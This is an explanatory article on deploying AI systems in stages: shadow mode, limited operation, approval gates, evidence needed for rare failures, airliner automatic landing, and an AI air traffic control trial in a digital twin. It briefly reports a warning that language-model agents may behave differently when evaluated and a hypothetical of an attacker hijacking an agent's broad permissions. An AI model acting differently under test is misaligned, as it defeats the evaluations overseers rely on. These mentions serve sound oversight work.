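# Graduated deployment of AI: shadow mode, limited operation and increasing autonomy

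## What shadow mode, limited operation and autonomy mean

Graduated deployment means introducing an AI system into real work in steps. An organisation first runs the system alongside the people who do the job, without letting its output affect the work. It then lets the system act within narrow limits, and gives it more authority if its record supports that. Hospitals, car makers, AI laboratories and other companies do versions of this under different names. They do it because live work includes cases that developers didn't think to collect for tests before release.

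The idea that automation comes in degrees is older than today's AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI systems by risk, traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea work. A later and better-known scale, SAE J3016, sorts automated driving into levels. Such scales describe how much a machine does on its own, but not how an organisation decides to move a system up a level, which depends mostly on evidence.

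### The three stages

Suppose an online shop receives claims for goods that arrived damaged. For each claim, a clerk decides whether to give a refund, send a replacement or refuse the claim. The shop gets an AI system that can make the same decision.

In *shadow mode*, the system receives the same live claims as the clerk, and the shop records its decisions but does not act on them. The customer gets the clerk's decision, and the clerk never sees the system's. Hospitals call this stage a *silent trial*. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) defines it as integrating an AI system into the operational systems it is meant for without affecting patient care.

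In *limited operation* the system's decisions take effect, but only for certain users, places, tasks or hours, or under human supervision. The shop might let the system settle claims under £30 from domestic customers on weekdays, with a clerk confirming every refusal before it goes out.

*Autonomy* is how far the system may act without a person approving or watching each action. Limited operation usually involves some autonomy already. The system has a great deal of it once it settles most of the shop's claims, day and night, and a supervisor reads a sample the next morning.

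The clerk's job changes as the system gains autonomy. During shadow mode she works as before, and the system's decisions are compared with hers. Later she approves what the system proposes or watches it work, and eventually she audits decisions that have already reached the customer.

### How shadow mode differs from other tests

Engineers use several other methods that sound similar. They differ in whether the inputs are live and whether the result affects anyone outside the organisation.

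| Method | Inputs | Do the system's decisions take effect? | What the shop can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on stored data | Last year's claims | No | Whether the system handles known cases |
| Shadow mode | Today's claims | No | Whether it handles current cases, in the real data feed |
| Trial split between two versions (A/B test) | Today's claims, divided between the versions | Yes, for part of the customers | Which version leads to better results |
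| Release to a small share of users | Today's claims from, say, 5% of customers | Yes, for that share | Whether anything breaks before everyone depends on it |

A test on stored data is quick and cheap, but it can greatly overstate how well a system works. *DEPLOYR*, a description of software for putting prediction models into hospital records, identifies one common cause. Researchers who assemble a stored dataset sometimes exclude patients for reasons that nobody could have known at the time of prediction. The shop would make the same mistake if it left out claims that customers later withdrew, since nobody knows which those will be on the day a claim arrives. A silent trial exposes the error because the live data include everybody. It also shows whether the data connections work. Performance can fall sharply on live data. In *The silent trial*, an account of a model for detecting obstructed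 kidneys in infants, the model's score fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when it was tested on live patients, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

*Shadow mode deployments*, by the machine-learning practitioner nlathia, describes a case similar to the invented shop. His team had built text classifiers to decide when a customer should get an automated answer. They had trained the classifiers on old conversations with tags they knew to be unreliable, so they wanted to test them before sending answers to real customers. They ran the classifiers on live conversations and logged each decision, but sent no automated answers. Staff checked a sample of the decisions by hand. Within days the team knew how often the classifiers were right when they chose an automated answer, and how many suitable conversations they missed.

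A/B tests and staged releases both belong to limited operation, because real people receive the system's decisions. In an A/B test, the organisation sends some traffic to each of two versions and keeps the one that performs better. In a staged release, it has already chosen a version and raises the share of users who receive it, for example from 5% towards 100%, as long as nothing goes wrong. Engineers call the first small share a *canary*, after the birds that miners once carried to detect gas. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text on learning by trial and reward, gives a typical order for safety-critical uses: tests on stored scenarios, stress tests in a simulator, a replay in a detailed software copy of the real installation, shadow mode, a canary with guardrails, and full deployment only once the operators have tested their means of monitoring and reversing it.

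A system is in shadow mode as long as its outputs are not used, even if it processes every customer's requests. It leaves shadow mode once it makes decisions for some customers, even if they are only 1% of the total. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* describes shadow models that receive all or a selected part of the live traffic, usually for days or weeks. AWS's *Shadow tests* describes a service that sends a copy of each live request to the new version but returns only the established version's answer to the caller.

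Shadow mode cannot measure the effects of using a system. It cannot show, for example, whether customers who get an instant refund buy more, or whether clerks stop reading claims carefully once a machine reads them too. *DEPLOYR* makes this point for medicine, where the final test of a model is how its introduction changes clinical or operational outcomes, and a good accuracy curve is no substitute. To measure such effects, an organisation has to let the system's decisions take effect, which some organisations are reluctant to do early. Nlathia gives the example of fraud monitoring, where cases are few and each one matters, so sending even a small percentage through an untried system is unattractive.

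### Four things an organisation can widen

When a system leaves shadow mode, its owner can extend its authority in four directions:

- who is served (domestic customers, then foreign ones);
- where and when the system works (weekdays in one warehouse's region, then nights and other regions);
- which actions it may take (replacements, then refunds, then refunds above £30);
- what the responsible person does (approves each decision beforehand, watches as it happens, or checks afterwards).

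The first three together make up the *operating domain*: the roads, weather, patients, tasks or hours for which someone has approved the system. The fourth is autonomy in the strict sense, which organisations often confuse with the operating domain. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes the two for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools. An agent that can only operate a calculator has few powers, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with nobody looking. An agent with a browser, a code editor and a file system can do much more, yet has low autonomy if it stops to ask its user before each step.

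Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and the agent helps on request, while an observer can only monitor. The same model with the same tools can operate at any level, so developers need not remove the approver just because a model scores well on tests. A less capable system can also reasonably run alone on a simple, well-bounded task.

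The three human roles in the shop's list have different weaknesses. Approval beforehand catches errors before they do damage, but only if the approver thinks about each proposal. People who see a machine's answer first tend to accept it even when there is evidence that it is wrong, which psychologists call *automation bias*. A clerk who has to confirm 300 proposals before lunch is likely to do this. A high approval rate in limited operation is therefore weaker evidence than agreement in shadow mode, where the clerk decides without seeing the system's choice. Someone watching the system has to notice a problem and act while there is still time; in a self-driving car, this person is called the *safety driver* or *monitor*. Checking afterwards takes the least work and suits actions that the shop can undo, such as sending a replacement, but not permanent ones, such as deleting a customer record.

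Six national cyber-security agencies from five countries, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, published guidance on AI agents in May 2026. They recommend that organisations monitor agents live and be able to interrupt them, require approval at decision points, and audit actions afterwards and be able to reverse them. They want people, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to extend access and autonomy in phases, which is stricter than much current practice.

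The agencies also use a hypothetical example to show how an organisation can grant an AI agent more authority through neglect, without anyone deciding to do so. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of the agent's access, and alters contracts and approves payments under its trusted name.

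A sensible owner loosens one restriction at a time. If the shop extends the system to foreign customers and stops requiring the clerk's approval in the same week, and complaints then double, the owner will not know which change to reverse.

### Gates and steps back

A *gate* is a stated condition that a system must meet before it moves to the next stage. For the shop, a usable gate would be no more than 350 errors in 10,000 shadow claims, fewer errors than the clerks made on the same claims, and no wrongful refund above £200, with the head of customer service signing the decision. This gate specifies a measure, a threshold and a person responsible, whereas "We will expand when we are comfortable" is not a gate because it specifies none of them. The shop writes the gate down before it looks at the results, because a team that picks the threshold afterwards will usually pick one that the system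 has already met.

A *step back* returns a system to an earlier stage or a narrower role after a failure or a change. The shop can reinstall the previous version of the software with the same authority it had before, which helps if an update caused the trouble. Or it can keep the current version and reduce its authority, for instance by having clerks confirm refusals again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both methods, with a means of reverting to known good behaviour and rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Their guidance uses continuous evaluation to decide both when to expand an agent's authority and when to reduce it.

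When the shop moves the system back to an earlier stage, people have to take over the work the system no longer does. If the shop has dismissed its clerks in the meantime, or kept them but let them lose practice, it will have nobody ready to do that work.

### Scoring a shadow comparison

Suppose the shop runs the system in shadow mode for 10,000 claims, and the system and the clerk choose the same outcome in 9,600 of them (all figures in this example are invented). The *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the system and the human made the same decision, is 96%.

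That leaves 400 disagreements, and the shop needs to know which answer was right in each. Deciding this is called *adjudication*, and it can be based on what later happened or on an independent expert's judgement. Here a senior claims handler reviews all 400 cases without knowing which answers came from the system and which from the clerk. She finds the system right in 250 cases and the clerk right in 120. In the other 30, one answer was a refund and the other a refusal, but the customer should have had a replacement.

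The 9,600 agreed cases also need checking, because both parties can make the same mistake. Reviewing all of them would take too long, so the handler checks a random sample of 500 and finds 5 wrong. This 1% error rate suggests about 96 shared errors among the 9,600.

| Group of claims | Number | System's errors | Clerk's errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disagreed, system right | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Disagreed, clerk right | 120 | 120 | 0 |
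| Disagreed, neither right | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Agreed, both wrong (estimate) | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Agreed, both right (estimate) | 9,504 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 246 | 376 |

The system made about 246 errors and the clerk about 376, which can't be worked out from the 96% agreement rate alone. If the 250 and the 120 were swapped, so that the clerk won most of the disputes, the agreement rate would still be 96%, but the system would have made 376 errors and the clerk 246. A system that copied all of the clerk's decisions, including the mistakes, would score 100%. A perfect system would score only 96.24%, because it would disagree with the clerk in the 376 cases that the clerk got wrong.

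*AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth, 2025) proposes agreement between the AI and a human as a gate. The human decides without seeing the AI's answer, which is sound, but every disagreement then counts as a task that requires a human, whoever was right. The system passes if the remaining share of tasks reaches a target such as 0.8. In the paper's one case study, a system stuck at 0.45 passed at 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering. The figure is a fine measure of how closely a system imitates the current staff, but if it were used as a safety gate, both versions of the shop's system would pass, including the one with 130 more errors.

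The sample of 500 is too small for the shop to be confident that the system meets the limit of 350 errors in the gate above. Five errors in 500 are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 0.3% to 2.3%, or roughly 30 to 220 shared errors. The system's total could then be between about 180 and 370. Its lead over the clerk is unaffected, because shared errors count equally against both. If the handler checked 2,000 agreed cases and again found 1% wrong, the range for the total would shrink to roughly 210 to 300, which is below the limit.

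Any such table also treats all errors as equal, which they seldom are. The 120 cases that the system lost might all be wrongful refusals, which hurt customers, while the clerk's extra errors were generous refunds. Judging disagreements by later outcomes can also mislead, because the outcome depends on the decision that somebody actually took. In hospitals, for example, the treatment a patient receives can change the event that a model predicted.

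### How much evidence rare failures demand

Common errors show up within a few thousand cases. For rare and serious failures, an organisation often has a record with no failures and has to decide how much weight to give it.

If a system fails with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing n cases without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n cases without failure, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because if the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

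Say the shop worries about one catastrophic error, such as publishing a customer's bank details, and handles 10,000 claims a week.

- After 250 clean cases the bound is 1.2%, or 1 in 83. The system could still leak details 120 times a week.
- After 10,000 clean cases it is 0.03%, which allows three leaks a week.
- After 1,000,000 clean cases it is 0.0003%, or three in a million. Collecting them would take the shop almost two years.

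The bound is the highest failure rate that the evidence does not rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. But a manager who approves a system after a pilot of 250 cases with no failures has ruled out only failure rates that most businesses would consider far too high.

Driving is the best-known application, because deaths are so rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove they are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. This is the rule of three again, with 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about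 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That figure is a minimum, since it assumes no deaths. Their formula gives about 435 million miles if one death occurs. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting that they are 20% safer than human drivers, if they are, they would need 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. The human benchmark also changes. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and RAND used 1.12 for 2015 when it repeated the argument in later testimony.

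A bigger fleet reduces the time needed, but not the miles. At the same pace, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months, but would still need about 17 years for the 11 billion. Injuries are much easier to study than deaths. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. Test-driving can therefore settle the question before release for frequent harms but not for deaths, and Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers also need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies. In graduated deployment, much of the evidence about the rarest failures can only come from limited operation, when the public is already exposed to them.

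The 3/n rule also assumes that the n cases came from the system now in use, and a software update weakens that assumption. Under a strict reading, each new version starts again at zero. Few organisations could work that way, and it would be excessive for a corrected spelling mistake, but whoever made the change must show that the old miles or claims still count. Kalra and Paddock note that verifying a change in performance by driving alone takes many millions of miles. Running the old and new versions on the same inputs and examining the cases where they differ takes less work, but only partly solves the problem. Uber does this with live predictions from a current model and its shadow.

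The other assumptions may also be wrong. If half of 10,000 claims come from one crushed lorry-load, the 10,000 are not all independent cases. A record from summer is weak evidence of how a system will perform at Christmas. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents built on language models may behave differently when they are being evaluated. If so, even a long clean record may show only how they behave under test.

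Finally, it matters whether the system's decisions affect the situations it faces next. They do in a *closed-loop test*, but not in an *open-loop test* such as shadow mode. The difference is small for the shop's claims, because one customer's refund hardly alters the next customer's claim, but it is large for a car. If a shadow system would have steered slightly too far left, its next decision still starts from where the human driver has put the car, whereas a system in control has to continue from its own error. A million clean open-loop cases can therefore put an upper limit on the rate of bad single decisions, but not on how often a series of slightly bad ones would end in a crash.

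## Automatic landing in airliners

In the 1960s, some airliners could land themselves with passengers on board. An automatic landing system steers the aircraft down a radio beam, raises the nose when the aircraft is just above the runway, and puts it on the ground. Airlines wanted this for fog, when pilots can't see well enough to land by hand. They first used it in clear weather, with a pilot watching the runway and ready to take over. Regulators then let them rely on it in worse and worse visibility.

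Automatic landing skipped shadow mode. The system flew the aircraft from the first test, so every landing was a closed-loop test. The operating domain widened over the years, almost entirely by allowing landings in lower visibility.

### From test airfields to passenger flights

The first known automatic landing took place in the United States in 1937, according to Air & Space's *The First Autolanding*. A Fokker with receivers tuned to five radio beacons descended and landed without help from its crew. Much of the work that led to airline use was British. Two government research teams merged into the Blind Landing Experimental Unit at Martlesham Heath, in the east of England. *Blind Faith* (Ferrier, 2024) recounts that by November 1945, engineers had equipped the airfield with a radio landing beam and the test aircraft with autopilot links and radio altimeters, which measure height above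 the ground.

Automatic landing took another twenty years to reach airline passengers. *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a thread on a pilots' forum, reports that in March 1964 Hawker Siddeley claimed the first fully automatic landings by an airliner designed for the purpose, after its Trident, a British three-engined jet, had made ten landings at two airfields. Crews could use the automatic flare, which raises the nose to soften the touchdown, on training flights but not yet with passengers.

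The Air Registration Board, which then approved British aircraft, cleared the automatic flare on 3 June 1965. A week later, a British European Airways flight carrying 80 passengers used it to land at Heathrow, according to the journal note *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965). Airways' *6/10/1965* calls this the first automatic landing of an airliner in scheduled service. *Ear‐to‐ground* makes the narrower claim of an "Autoflare" landing, and the weather was fair.

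Landing in real fog with passengers took longer. In *Trident Autoland*, another forum thread, a contributor quotes a claim that a Caravelle of the French airline Air Inter made the first such landing on 9 January 1969, two months after the French authorities gave operational approval. The other thread dates a French approval to March 1967, so the two may refer to different permissions. French test flights had begun in 1963, more than five years before the reported landing.

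### Decision height, runway visual range and the three categories

Regulators describe bad weather with two numbers. The *decision height* is the height at which pilots must break off the landing if they can't yet see the lights or markings they need. The *runway visual range* is the distance a pilot can see along the runway, which airports usually measure with instruments beside it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, combines the two into landing categories. The definitions below come from its 2018 guidance for airlines that want to land in poor visibility, *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations*.

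| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or higher | 1,800 feet (550 m) or more |
| II | Lower than Category I, but at least 100 feet | At least 1,000 feet (300 m) |
| III | Below 100 feet, or none at all | Below 1,000 feet |

An airliner flying at 130 knots and descending at the usual angle of 3 degrees is about 17 seconds from the ground at 200 feet and about 9 seconds at 100 feet. In 2018 the lowest visual range the FAA authorised for American airlines was 300 feet. At 130 knots an aircraft covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, far too little time for a pilot to judge a landing by eye and correct it.

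The visibility limits came down slowly. In December 1971 the FAA (1971) described a "gradual, conservative reduction" that had reached a visual range of 1,200 feet, and set out what airlines needed to go lower. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Landing Weather Minima*, from 1984, covered Categories IIIa and IIIb, subdivisions that the agency dropped in 2011. By the time of the FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999), a suitably equipped airline could gradually lower its limit to 300 feet.

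### Why landings in clear weather count as evidence

The automatic landing system follows the same radio signals in clear weather and in fog. Fog mainly removes the pilot's view of the runway, which makes a bad landing harder to rescue. An airline can therefore collect evidence about the system in clear weather, when the pilot can more easily take over. If the aircraft drifts off line, the pilot disconnects the system and lands by hand, or climbs away and tries again. Nobody is hurt, and the crew records the failure in a logbook.

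Landings in clear weather are an imperfect test of how the system will perform in fog. Aircraft and vehicles near the beam's antennas can distort it. Controllers keep that area clear in fog, but in good weather the crew may have to ask them to do so. The FAA warns that demonstrations on runways equipped only for Category I are more likely to end in an unsuccessful landing, and it wants airlines to find the cause of each failure. A failure caused by a taxiing aircraft distorting the beam is little evidence of how the autopilot will perform when the area is kept clear.

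A clear-weather record also provides little evidence of how well pilots supervise when they can't see. In clear weather they can check the system against the runway itself, but in the thickest fog they have little besides the instruments. The FAA requires displays and warnings good enough for the pilots to verify that the aircraft will touch down in the right zone. It wants the crew to be able to intervene, but it doesn't accept an automatic system that depends on their intervention.

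How much the crew must see depends on what happens when part of the landing system fails. A *fail-passive* system disconnects without disturbing the flight path, and the pilot has to take over. The FAA's 1999 guidance let airlines use such systems with a decision height as low as 50 feet and a visual range as low as 600 feet. A *fail-operational* system can lose any single component and still finish the landing, so the pilot's job changes from landing the aircraft to deciding whether the system is still fit to land it. Crews using one have an *alert height* instead of a decision height. If a redundant part fails above the alert height, they climb away; if it fails below, the remaining parts complete the landing.

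### What an airline has to demonstrate

The manufacturer normally shows once, when the aircraft type is certified, that the system can land safely. Each airline must then show that its own crews, mechanics and procedures can keep it working. The FAA presents its circular as one acceptable way of doing this, though not the only one. An airline that has only ever flown in Category I, and wants to go all the way to Category III, normally goes through these steps:

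| Stage | Lowest visual range allowed | What the airline must complete |
|---|---:|---|
| Demonstration landings | Category I limits | 100 landings, 90% of them successful |
| First validation phase | 1,200 feet | 6 months |
| Second validation phase | 700 or 600 feet, depending on the aircraft's approval | 6 months |
| Full authorisation | 400 or 300 feet | Continued reporting |

The lowest limit, 300 feet, also requires a fail-operational system for steering along the runway after touchdown. An FAA inspector must watch at least a tenth of the required landings, and the inspector assigned to the airline decides whether it may start the next phase. The airline already lands in poor visibility during the two validation phases, but the phases are mainly for studying its maintenance and procedures.

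Airlines must meet these conditions before moving on, but the conditions have changed over the years. In 1999 the FAA asked for at least 100 successful landings, so an airline had to make up for every failure with another landing. But it let newcomers start at a visual range of 1,000 feet, while the later circular starts them at 1,200. Airlines with more experience need fewer landings, in some cases only 25. Small operators can also negotiate a lower number, and the FAA has let some do up to half of the landings in an approved simulator.

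An attempt can fail because the landing is unsatisfactory or because the system disconnects. Under the 1999 guidance, crews had to record every attempt, including those they abandoned, with the reason and the height at which they gave up. They also noted how far from the centreline and from the start of the runway the wheels touched. A landing was satisfactory if the aircraft came down in the desired area and any sideways drift was small enough to correct without unusual skill. Recording abandoned attempts matters because an airline that logged only completed landings would overstate its success rate.

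After repeated failures, the airline may have to make more landings, accept a limit on wind or modify the system. Reports have to separate faults in the aircraft from faulty ground signals and from mistakes by air traffic control, such as turning an aircraft towards the runway too late for it to settle on the beam.

For foreign airlines, the FAA accepts equivalent criteria from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, or from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency. A foreign airline with more than six months of Category II or III experience on the aircraft type may get American authorisation on that basis. The FAA generally requires no separate demonstration period if the airline's own country doesn't, although difficult airports can be an exception.

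### Keeping the authorisation, and losing it

For at least a year after approval, the airline sends the FAA a monthly count of satisfactory and unsatisfactory approaches. For each unsatisfactory approach, it identifies the airport and the individual aircraft and gives an explanation. If a fault forces the crew to intervene below 100 feet in weather worse than Category I, the airline must report it as soon as possible.

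Each aircraft also needs its own permission, which can lapse. An aircraft normally keeps its Category III status only if a crew has used the system satisfactorily within the past 30 days, or mechanics have passed it in a ground check. For Category II the interval is six months. Crews therefore keep making automatic landings in fine weather long after the airline has earned its approval. In 1999 the FAA told airlines to keep an aircraft with a recurring fault out of low-visibility service until they had verified the repair.

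An airline can also have its whole approval restricted or withdrawn, but the rules for this are much looser. The FAA's chapter on corrective action doesn't set a number of failures at which approval ends. The FAA expects the airline to act first, and its examples include retraining, wind limits, modifications and a return to higher visibility limits. The guidance is more definite when an airline with Category II approval installs new flight controls. If the differences mean that crews can't fly safely under the existing approval, the airline should lose that approval until it has completed the demonstration landings again.

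Regulators therefore have figures to guide them when expanding the use of automatic landing, but rely mostly on judgement when scaling it back. This is a weakness in principle, because a regulator has to argue each withdrawal on its merits. It is less of a problem here than it would be in many businesses, because scaling back causes so little disruption. The aircraft keeps flying, its pilots still land by hand in ordinary weather, and in fog they wait or divert to another airport.

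### Why counted landings could not prove safety

British regulators worked to a target of about one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings. By the 3/n rule, showing from experience alone that a system met this target would take 30 million landings without a fatal accident. An airline making 1,000 automatic landings a day would need 82 years.

The 100 demonstration landings are meant to catch poor maintenance, bad procedures and unsuitable runways, which show up often enough for 100 landings to reveal them. They are far too few to prove that passengers will survive. Even 100 successes would only rule out failure rates above 3%, and the FAA accepts ten failures, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. In clear weather, though, a failure usually means that the pilot takes over.

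Engineers had to find other ways to estimate how often rare events would happen, and one is simulation. They build a model of the aircraft and its controls, check it against real flights, and then run it through far more landings than anyone could fly, varying the wind, the weight and the errors in the beam. From the spread of touchdown points, they can estimate how often the aircraft would land short or too far to one side. The FAA's 1999 guidance provides for validating the simulator, simulating landings and confirming the results with flight tests, and it includes a wind model so that applicants don't have to develop their own.

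The other method is fault analysis. Suppose an aircraft has two independent autopilots, and each fails during the final half-minute of one landing in 50,000 (the figures are invented). Both would fail together in one landing in 2.5 billion. That is too rare to observe, but engineers can measure each autopilot's failure rate and multiply the two.

The calculation holds only if the two autopilots fail independently. If both depend on one power supply, and it fails once in a million landings, the real rate of double failures is about 2,500 times the calculated one. Much of the work therefore goes into finding anything that could disable both autopilots at once.

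The FAA requires a Category III aircraft to be able to land or climb away safely after any failure, unless the applicant shows that the failure is "extremely improbable", meaning a chance of about one in a billion or less. Losing all the redundant landing systems below the alert height must be rarer than one in ten million, and the pilots must get a warning if it happens. An airline could not confirm either figure from its logbooks, though it could use them to find that an assumption behind the figures is wrong.

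### An automatic landing for when the pilot cannot fly

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, took a different approach with Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft whose pilot has collapsed. A passenger can turn it on by pressing a button, or it turns on automatically when the pilot stops responding. It then chooses an airport, announces the planned landing by radio, lands and stops the engine.

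Owners can't build up a record of routine use, because the system is for emergencies only. Test pilots can rehearse the landings, but the safety argument has to rely even more on simulation and fault analysis than it does for an airliner. An airline crew that doesn't trust its system in fog can usually land somewhere else, whereas a passenger alone with an unconscious pilot will probably die without help. A failure rate that would be unacceptable in an airliner could therefore still save most of the people who need this system.

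The first reported use in a real emergency came in December 2025, when a twin-engined King Air landed itself near Denver after losing cabin pressure. Its two pilots were reportedly conscious and chose to leave the system in control. If so, this was not quite the emergency the system was designed for. One successful landing is also little evidence of how often it would fail.

### What would change with a learned system

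In all of these systems, engineers wrote the rules that turn a measured error, such as being ten feet left of the beam, into a movement of the controls. They can list the components, work out what happens when each one breaks, and run the same rules in a simulator.

A learned system, such as a neural network that steers from camera images, gets its behaviour from examples. It can give a badly wrong answer even when every component is working, and engineers can't predict when this will happen by analysing component failures. So more of the evidence that it is safe has to come from testing individual cases, and rare failures are the hardest to rule out this way. Aviation regulators are developing separate rules for such systems.

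In 1999 the FAA allowed an experienced Category III airline to introduce a new version of its flight-guidance software, and keep using its lowest visibility limits, without repeating the demonstration landings. That is reasonable when engineers can trace which functions a change affects. But retraining a neural network can alter its response to almost any input, so landings made with the old version would be much weaker evidence for the new one.

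Engineered systems can still become outdated even if nobody changes them. Many aircraft store a table of the difference between true and magnetic north, but this difference changes as the Earth's magnetic field shifts. If the course calculated from the table differs too much from the published runway course, typically by three or four degrees, the autopilot may disconnect. The FAA therefore tells airlines to check with the manufacturer that the stored data suit the airports where they plan to land automatically.

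## An AI air traffic controller tested beside human controllers

Project Bluebird is a British research project studying how much of an air traffic controller's job AI can do. Its partners are NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, the Alan Turing Institute, which is the national institute for AI, and the University of Exeter. NATS says the team has more than 40 experts. NATS shares the cost with UKRI, the government's research funder. The team has built several competing programs, called agents, which control only simulated aircraft.

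Automatic landing did not need shadow mode because a pilot was there to take over. A bad instruction in busy airspace can endanger several aircraft at once, so the Bluebird team started with simulation and planned a form of shadow mode next.

### What a controller does in one sector

The London Area Control Centre divides its airspace into 32 sectors, as Pepper, Keane and colleagues explain in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026). The centre combines these sectors into larger blocks to balance the work, and usually has 5 to 15 blocks open. One controller normally gives the instructions in each block, often with a second planning ahead.

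The controller watches the traffic on radar and tells pilots by radio to climb, descend, turn or change speed. She must keep any two aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. She must also hand each aircraft to the next sector at a place and height agreed with that sector's controller.

Besides keeping those distances, trainees learn what controllers call *ensuring* separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft safe even if the controller never speaks to them again. In an invented example, one aircraft is cruising at 30,000 feet, and the pilot of another at 26,000 feet wants to climb to 34,000 feet across its path. The controller may expect the second aircraft to be well above the first before they meet, but it might climb slowly, or its radio might fail. So she clears it only to 29,000 feet, and allows the rest of the climb once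 the two have passed.

Today's software predicts flight paths and warns of conflicts, but the controller works out what to do about them. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) argue that progress in automation has been slow partly because academic researchers have tended to simplify the job to suit their methods.

### Why the test needs a simulated airspace

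In ordinary shadow mode, an agent would receive the live radar picture and the team would record its instructions. This method works for refund claims, but in air traffic control it stops working as soon as the agent and the controller disagree.

Suppose two aircraft are converging. The controller turns the first one right, while the agent would have told the second one to descend. The real pilots follow the controller's instruction, so the radar never shows whether the descent would have worked. A minute later, the agent receives a radar picture in which the controller has already solved the problem, so its next instruction doesn't test its earlier plan.

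The team's answer is BluebirdDT, a *digital twin*, which is a simulated copy of a real system that engineers keep up to date with data from the original. It contains the sectors, routes, flight plans and weather, and can draw on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The researchers choose one or more sectors for the agent to control. Outside those sectors, the aircraft in the twin copy the movements of real ones, using recordings or a live feed. When an aircraft comes under the agent's control, the twin simulates its movements instead, so that it can follow the agent's instructions. The aircraft stays simulated until it leaves the airspace.

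This makes the test closed-loop, unlike the open-loop tests that car makers run in shadow mode. But the results of the agent's decisions come from a simulation, and the surrounding traffic doesn't react to them. If the agent sends an aircraft into the next sector 2,000 feet higher than the real one flew, the copied aircraft there carry on as before. The team can partly avoid this by having human controllers run the neighbouring sectors inside the twin.

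### How accurate the twin is

The twin has to predict how an aircraft will respond to an instruction without knowing how heavy it is, exactly what wind it will meet or how its pilot likes to fly. The industry's standard model, BADA, works from the balance of energy. Apart from a temperature correction, the formula is:

rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ weight × energy share

The energy share is the part of the spare power that goes into gaining height rather than speed. BADA gives one value for each aircraft type, although two aircraft of the same type often climb differently.

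BluebirdDT keeps the formula but learns some of its inputs from past flights. For a descent, these are drag and airspeed. The average curve for the aircraft type gives a single best prediction, and the model adds random amounts of the typical deviations from that curve to produce other plausible descents.

To test the best prediction, Pepper and colleagues started the twin from real aircraft positions, gave it the instructions that controllers had actually issued, and compared the simulated flights with the radar record. For descending Boeing 737-800s during one week in July 2019, the average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, against 1,009 for BADA. Even with this large improvement, an error of 566 feet per minute in the same direction for two minutes would put the aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its true height, which is more than the required vertical separation of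 1,000 feet. The twin might therefore show a near miss when the real aircraft would have been safely separated, or fail to show a real one.

The week may also have been easy. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's training data came from July to September 2019, a period that includes that week. Results from that week are weak evidence about performance in winter weather or today's traffic.

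These errors limit any comparison between an agent and a controller. If replaying the controller's own instructions in the twin puts aircraft some distance from where they really went, a difference of that size between the agent's traffic and hers can't be attributed to their instructions. Running both sets of instructions through the twin would be fairer than comparing the agent's simulated traffic with the controller's real traffic.

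Some of a controller's instructions don't work in the twin. It has no holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, and it treats "at least this speed" as "exactly this speed". Keane and colleagues describe the evidence needed to show that the twin is accurate enough for training and testing agents, but they don't claim to have collected it all yet.

### The exam for trainee controllers, adapted for machines

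NATS trainees begin with a five-month course in which they practise on about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway. They must pass this course before advanced training. After 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, Carvell and colleagues turned the course into an assessment for AI agents called Machine Basic Training. Agents can practise on the training exercises as often as their developers like, but the exam exercises stay hidden.

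The course grades six competencies, and the machine version keeps four:

- safety, which includes ensuring separation as well as maintaining it;
- controlling, meaning well-chosen and well-timed instructions;
- planning for traffic that has yet to arrive;
- coordination, meaning that aircraft leave the sector as agreed.

The test leaves out communication, because the agents send their instructions as computer commands rather than by voice. It also leaves out human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

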